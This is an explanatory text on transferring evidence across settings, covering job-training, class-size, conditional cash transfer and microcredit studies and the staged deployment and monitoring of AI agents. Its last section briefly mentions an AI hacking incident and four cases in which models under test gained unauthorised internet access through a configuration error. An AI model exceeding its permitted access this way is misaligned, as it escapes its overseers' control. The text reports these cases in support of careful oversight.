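Outcomes among untreated people can help show whether a new environment is unusual. A World Bank blog post describes a study by Carlos Flores and Oscar Mitnik of a job-training experiment in five American cities. They measured how far apart the cities' control groups were in the share of people who found work within two years. The distance was 0.121 before adjustment, 0.099 after adjusting for personal characteristics and 0.041 after also adjusting for local economic conditions. Chance alone would have produced about 0.020. Leaving out Riverside, California, where conditions were very different, reduced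 the distance further. A city whose labour market resembles those of the other four could probably rely on the existing evidence, although similar control groups don't guarantee similar treatment effects. A city like Riverside would have more reason to run its own study.

### Local evidence without an experiment

A planner who can't run an experiment may still have local data on people who chose the treatment themselves. Estimates from such data are usually biased, but Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, argue that they can be more accurate than an experiment from elsewhere. They compare the mean squared errors:

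$$\text{local: } \sigma_L^2+b^2,\qquad \text{imported: } \sigma_E^2+\omega^2.$$

The $\sigma^2$ terms are sampling variances, $b$ is the bias of the local estimate, and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of true effects across sites. With large samples, the local estimate is better if $b$ is smaller than $\omega$.

In an Indian experiment, for example, adding ten pupils to a class changed test scores by +0.064 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. An ordinary regression on data from the same study gave +0.027, an error of 0.037. Using the result of a well-known American experiment, −0.27, would have given an error of 0.33. *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development* (Pritchett, 2021) makes a similar comparison for private schooling across many countries. Under assumptions that Pritchett considers plausible, relying only on the rigorous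 evidence gives a typical error three times as large as using each country's own biased estimate does.

Pritchett and Sandefur also argue that assuming the same effect everywhere is logically incoherent when non-experimental estimates vary widely, because differences in bias would then have to explain all the variation. The World Bank economist Berk Özler replies that bias can differ greatly between places, even in direction. In an example from Pritchett and Sandefur's own paper, the best students in Tanzania went to public secondary schools, while rich families in Colombia often chose private ones. Özler is right that the assumption isn't incoherent, although it may well be false.

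Özler also objects that some of the variation comes from a single study, which found that cutting class size by ten students changed scores by 3.5 standard deviations. Pritchett and Sandefur call that result suspect and their own calculations illustrative. *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) extends the argument to microcredit, but Meager later found that most of the variation between microcredit trials was sampling noise.

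A more serious problem is that the planner doesn't know $b$. Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, measured it in 44 development trials where some people didn't follow their random assignment. This let them compare the experimental estimate with a non-experimental one from the same trial. Their best non-experimental method compared people who did and didn't take up the programme, using machine learning to adjust for differences in their recorded characteristics. Its bias averaged only −0.047 standard deviations of the outcome, but varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Even with unlimited data, such an estimate therefore has an effective standard error of 0.165. A trial in which everyone follows their assignment reaches the same standard error with only 148 people, since $2/\sqrt{148}$ is about 0.165. If the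 offer of a programme changes take-up by only 25 percentage points, the trial needs about 2,400 people.

For programmes like these, local non-experimental data should therefore predict better than the average of many trials elsewhere only if true effects vary by more than about 0.165 standard deviations. A planner can also combine the two. Suppose the local estimate is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.165, and the forecast from trials elsewhere is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.13 if the errors are independent.

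A small local trial would often be better than either, and the two sides mostly agree about this. Pritchett and Sandefur want far more randomised trials, built into the work of the organisations that run programmes, and Özler sees no substitute for experimenting locally.

### Judging methods by the decisions they lead to

An error in a forecast matters only if it leads to a worse decision. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, therefore score forecasting methods by the policies they would have recommended. They used trials of payments to families whose children attend school:

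1. Each method got the full data from a trial in Mexico, but only characteristics and some untreated outcomes from Morocco.
2. It recommended which Moroccan children should be eligible, counting both the expected gain in enrolment and the cost of the payments.
3. The researchers used the results of a Moroccan trial to estimate how well each recommendation would have worked.

The simplest method applied the Mexican effect for each age and sex to Moroccan children and recommended paying for 13 percent of them. This raised enrolment by 3.5 percentage points less than paying for everyone, but after costs it did better by the equivalent of 6.5 points. A method based on random forests used many more characteristics and did significantly worse than the simple one after costs. Gechter and colleagues suspect it learned quirks of the Mexican programme. An economic model of families' decisions recommended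 paying for almost nobody and did about as well as the simple method.

These preliminary results come from one pair of countries, so they don't establish that simple methods are generally better, but they show how useful basic local data can be. The researchers valued a year of payments for a six-year-old at 0.09 years of schooling. If 98 percent of six-year-olds already attend school, the payments can raise enrolment by at most 2 percentage points but cost the equivalent of about 9. A planner could therefore rule out the programme for that age group without a trial.

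### Where to put the next study

The best site for a study depends on what evidence already exists. If there will be only one study, Dehejia and colleagues recommend the site whose characteristics are closest on average to those of all the others. If some sites have already been studied, they recommend the site least like them, since forecasts are least reliable there. Among towns with unemployment rates of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12 percent, the first study would go to the town with 6 percent and the second to the town with 12 percent.

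Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, choose sites by how good the resulting policies would be. They start with a prior, based partly on an economic model, for how effects at different sites are related, and apply it to data from South Asia. They find that policies based on randomly chosen sites do much worse than policies based on the best sites, and so do policies based on the sites with the largest expected effects. The second finding fits Opower's experience, in which results from the first ten sites overstated the savings at later ones.

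However, a sophisticated method for choosing sites can do worse than random choice. *AExGym* (2024), a set of benchmarks for designing experiments, includes a test on microcredit sites, where the aim was to study a few and predict whether the effect was positive or negative at the rest. Choosing sites at random worked better than an "optimal design" method that used their characteristics.

One possible reason is that such methods rely on a model of how effects vary, and often select extreme sites. Suppose a course adds 10 points in a town with 4 percent unemployment, and 6 points wherever unemployment is 8 percent or more. Studying towns at 4 and 12 percent gives the most precise estimate of a straight line, but that line predicts 8 points at 8 percent unemployment, where the true effect is 6. The average effects of microcredit are also close to zero, so their signs are hard to predict from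 any set of sites.

### Staged use of AI systems

A firm can study an AI system in its own environment by giving the system more freedom in stages. The table shows what the firm can learn at each stage.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the tested conditions | Cases unlike those in the tests | Differences that nobody thought to list |
| Running the system without letting it act | Its accuracy on the firm's own cases | How people and events respond to its actions |
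| Limited release | Common failures, and the system's benefit if chance decides who gets it | Rare failures, and effects that appear only at scale |
| Monitoring with a rule for withdrawal | An increase in the failures that staff record | Failures that nobody notices |

Developers of self-driving cars declare the conditions a system is designed for, such as certain roads, weather and traffic, and call them its *operational design domain*. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the domain is part of any claim about a system's performance, and that a claim about other conditions needs more evidence. A firm might declare that it has tested an agent on English invoices under \$10,000 from existing suppliers, using a particular model version and set of tools. Staff would then handle French invoices themselves.

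In the second stage, the agent proposes payments while staff continue to decide. This can reveal conditional shift, because the firm sees the right answers for its own cases. But if the agent would have rejected an invoice that staff paid, nobody learns how the supplier would have reacted. When UK AISI replayed the Mythos 5 hacking incident in 2026, it used simulated replies, which may differ from real ones. The firm must also make sure that the agent really cannot act. In the four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic found in 2026, a configuration error had connected models under test to the real internet.

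A limited release works best if staff or cases are randomly chosen to get the system, since this makes it a local randomised trial. Running the trial early may be wise, because staff who already depend on a tool may refuse to work without it, as some of METR's developers did.

A small release can't rule out rare failures. If a firm has no serious failures in 1,000 jobs and moves straight to 100,000, it could still see about 300. If it moves to 10,000 jobs first, it should expect at most about 30. For very rare events, even a large release may be too small. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, but they also cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in severe outcomes.

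Monitoring data are easy to misread. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their mileage and how often the automated system disengaged. Lin and colleagues point out that the companies test on different routes and in different conditions, so a lower disengagement rate doesn't mean a safer car. Federal crash reports don't adjust for mileage, and several reports may describe the same crash. Regulators can use both sources to spot problems, but neither is enough on its own to rank the companies by safety.

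Before releasing an agent, a firm should choose its rule for withdrawing it, while nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. Suppose an error rate of 1 percent is acceptable, and the firm will withdraw the agent if staff find 18 or more errors in a month of 1,000 jobs. If the true rate is 1 percent, the chance of a false alarm is a little over 1 percent each month, or about 15 percent over a year. If the true rate rises to 2 percent, the firm has about a 70 percent chance of catching it in the first month. But if staff notice only half of the errors, a true rate of 2 percent looks like 1 percent, and the rule will rarely trigger. The firm therefore needs to check a random sample of jobs thoroughly as well, including jobs that seem to have gone well.
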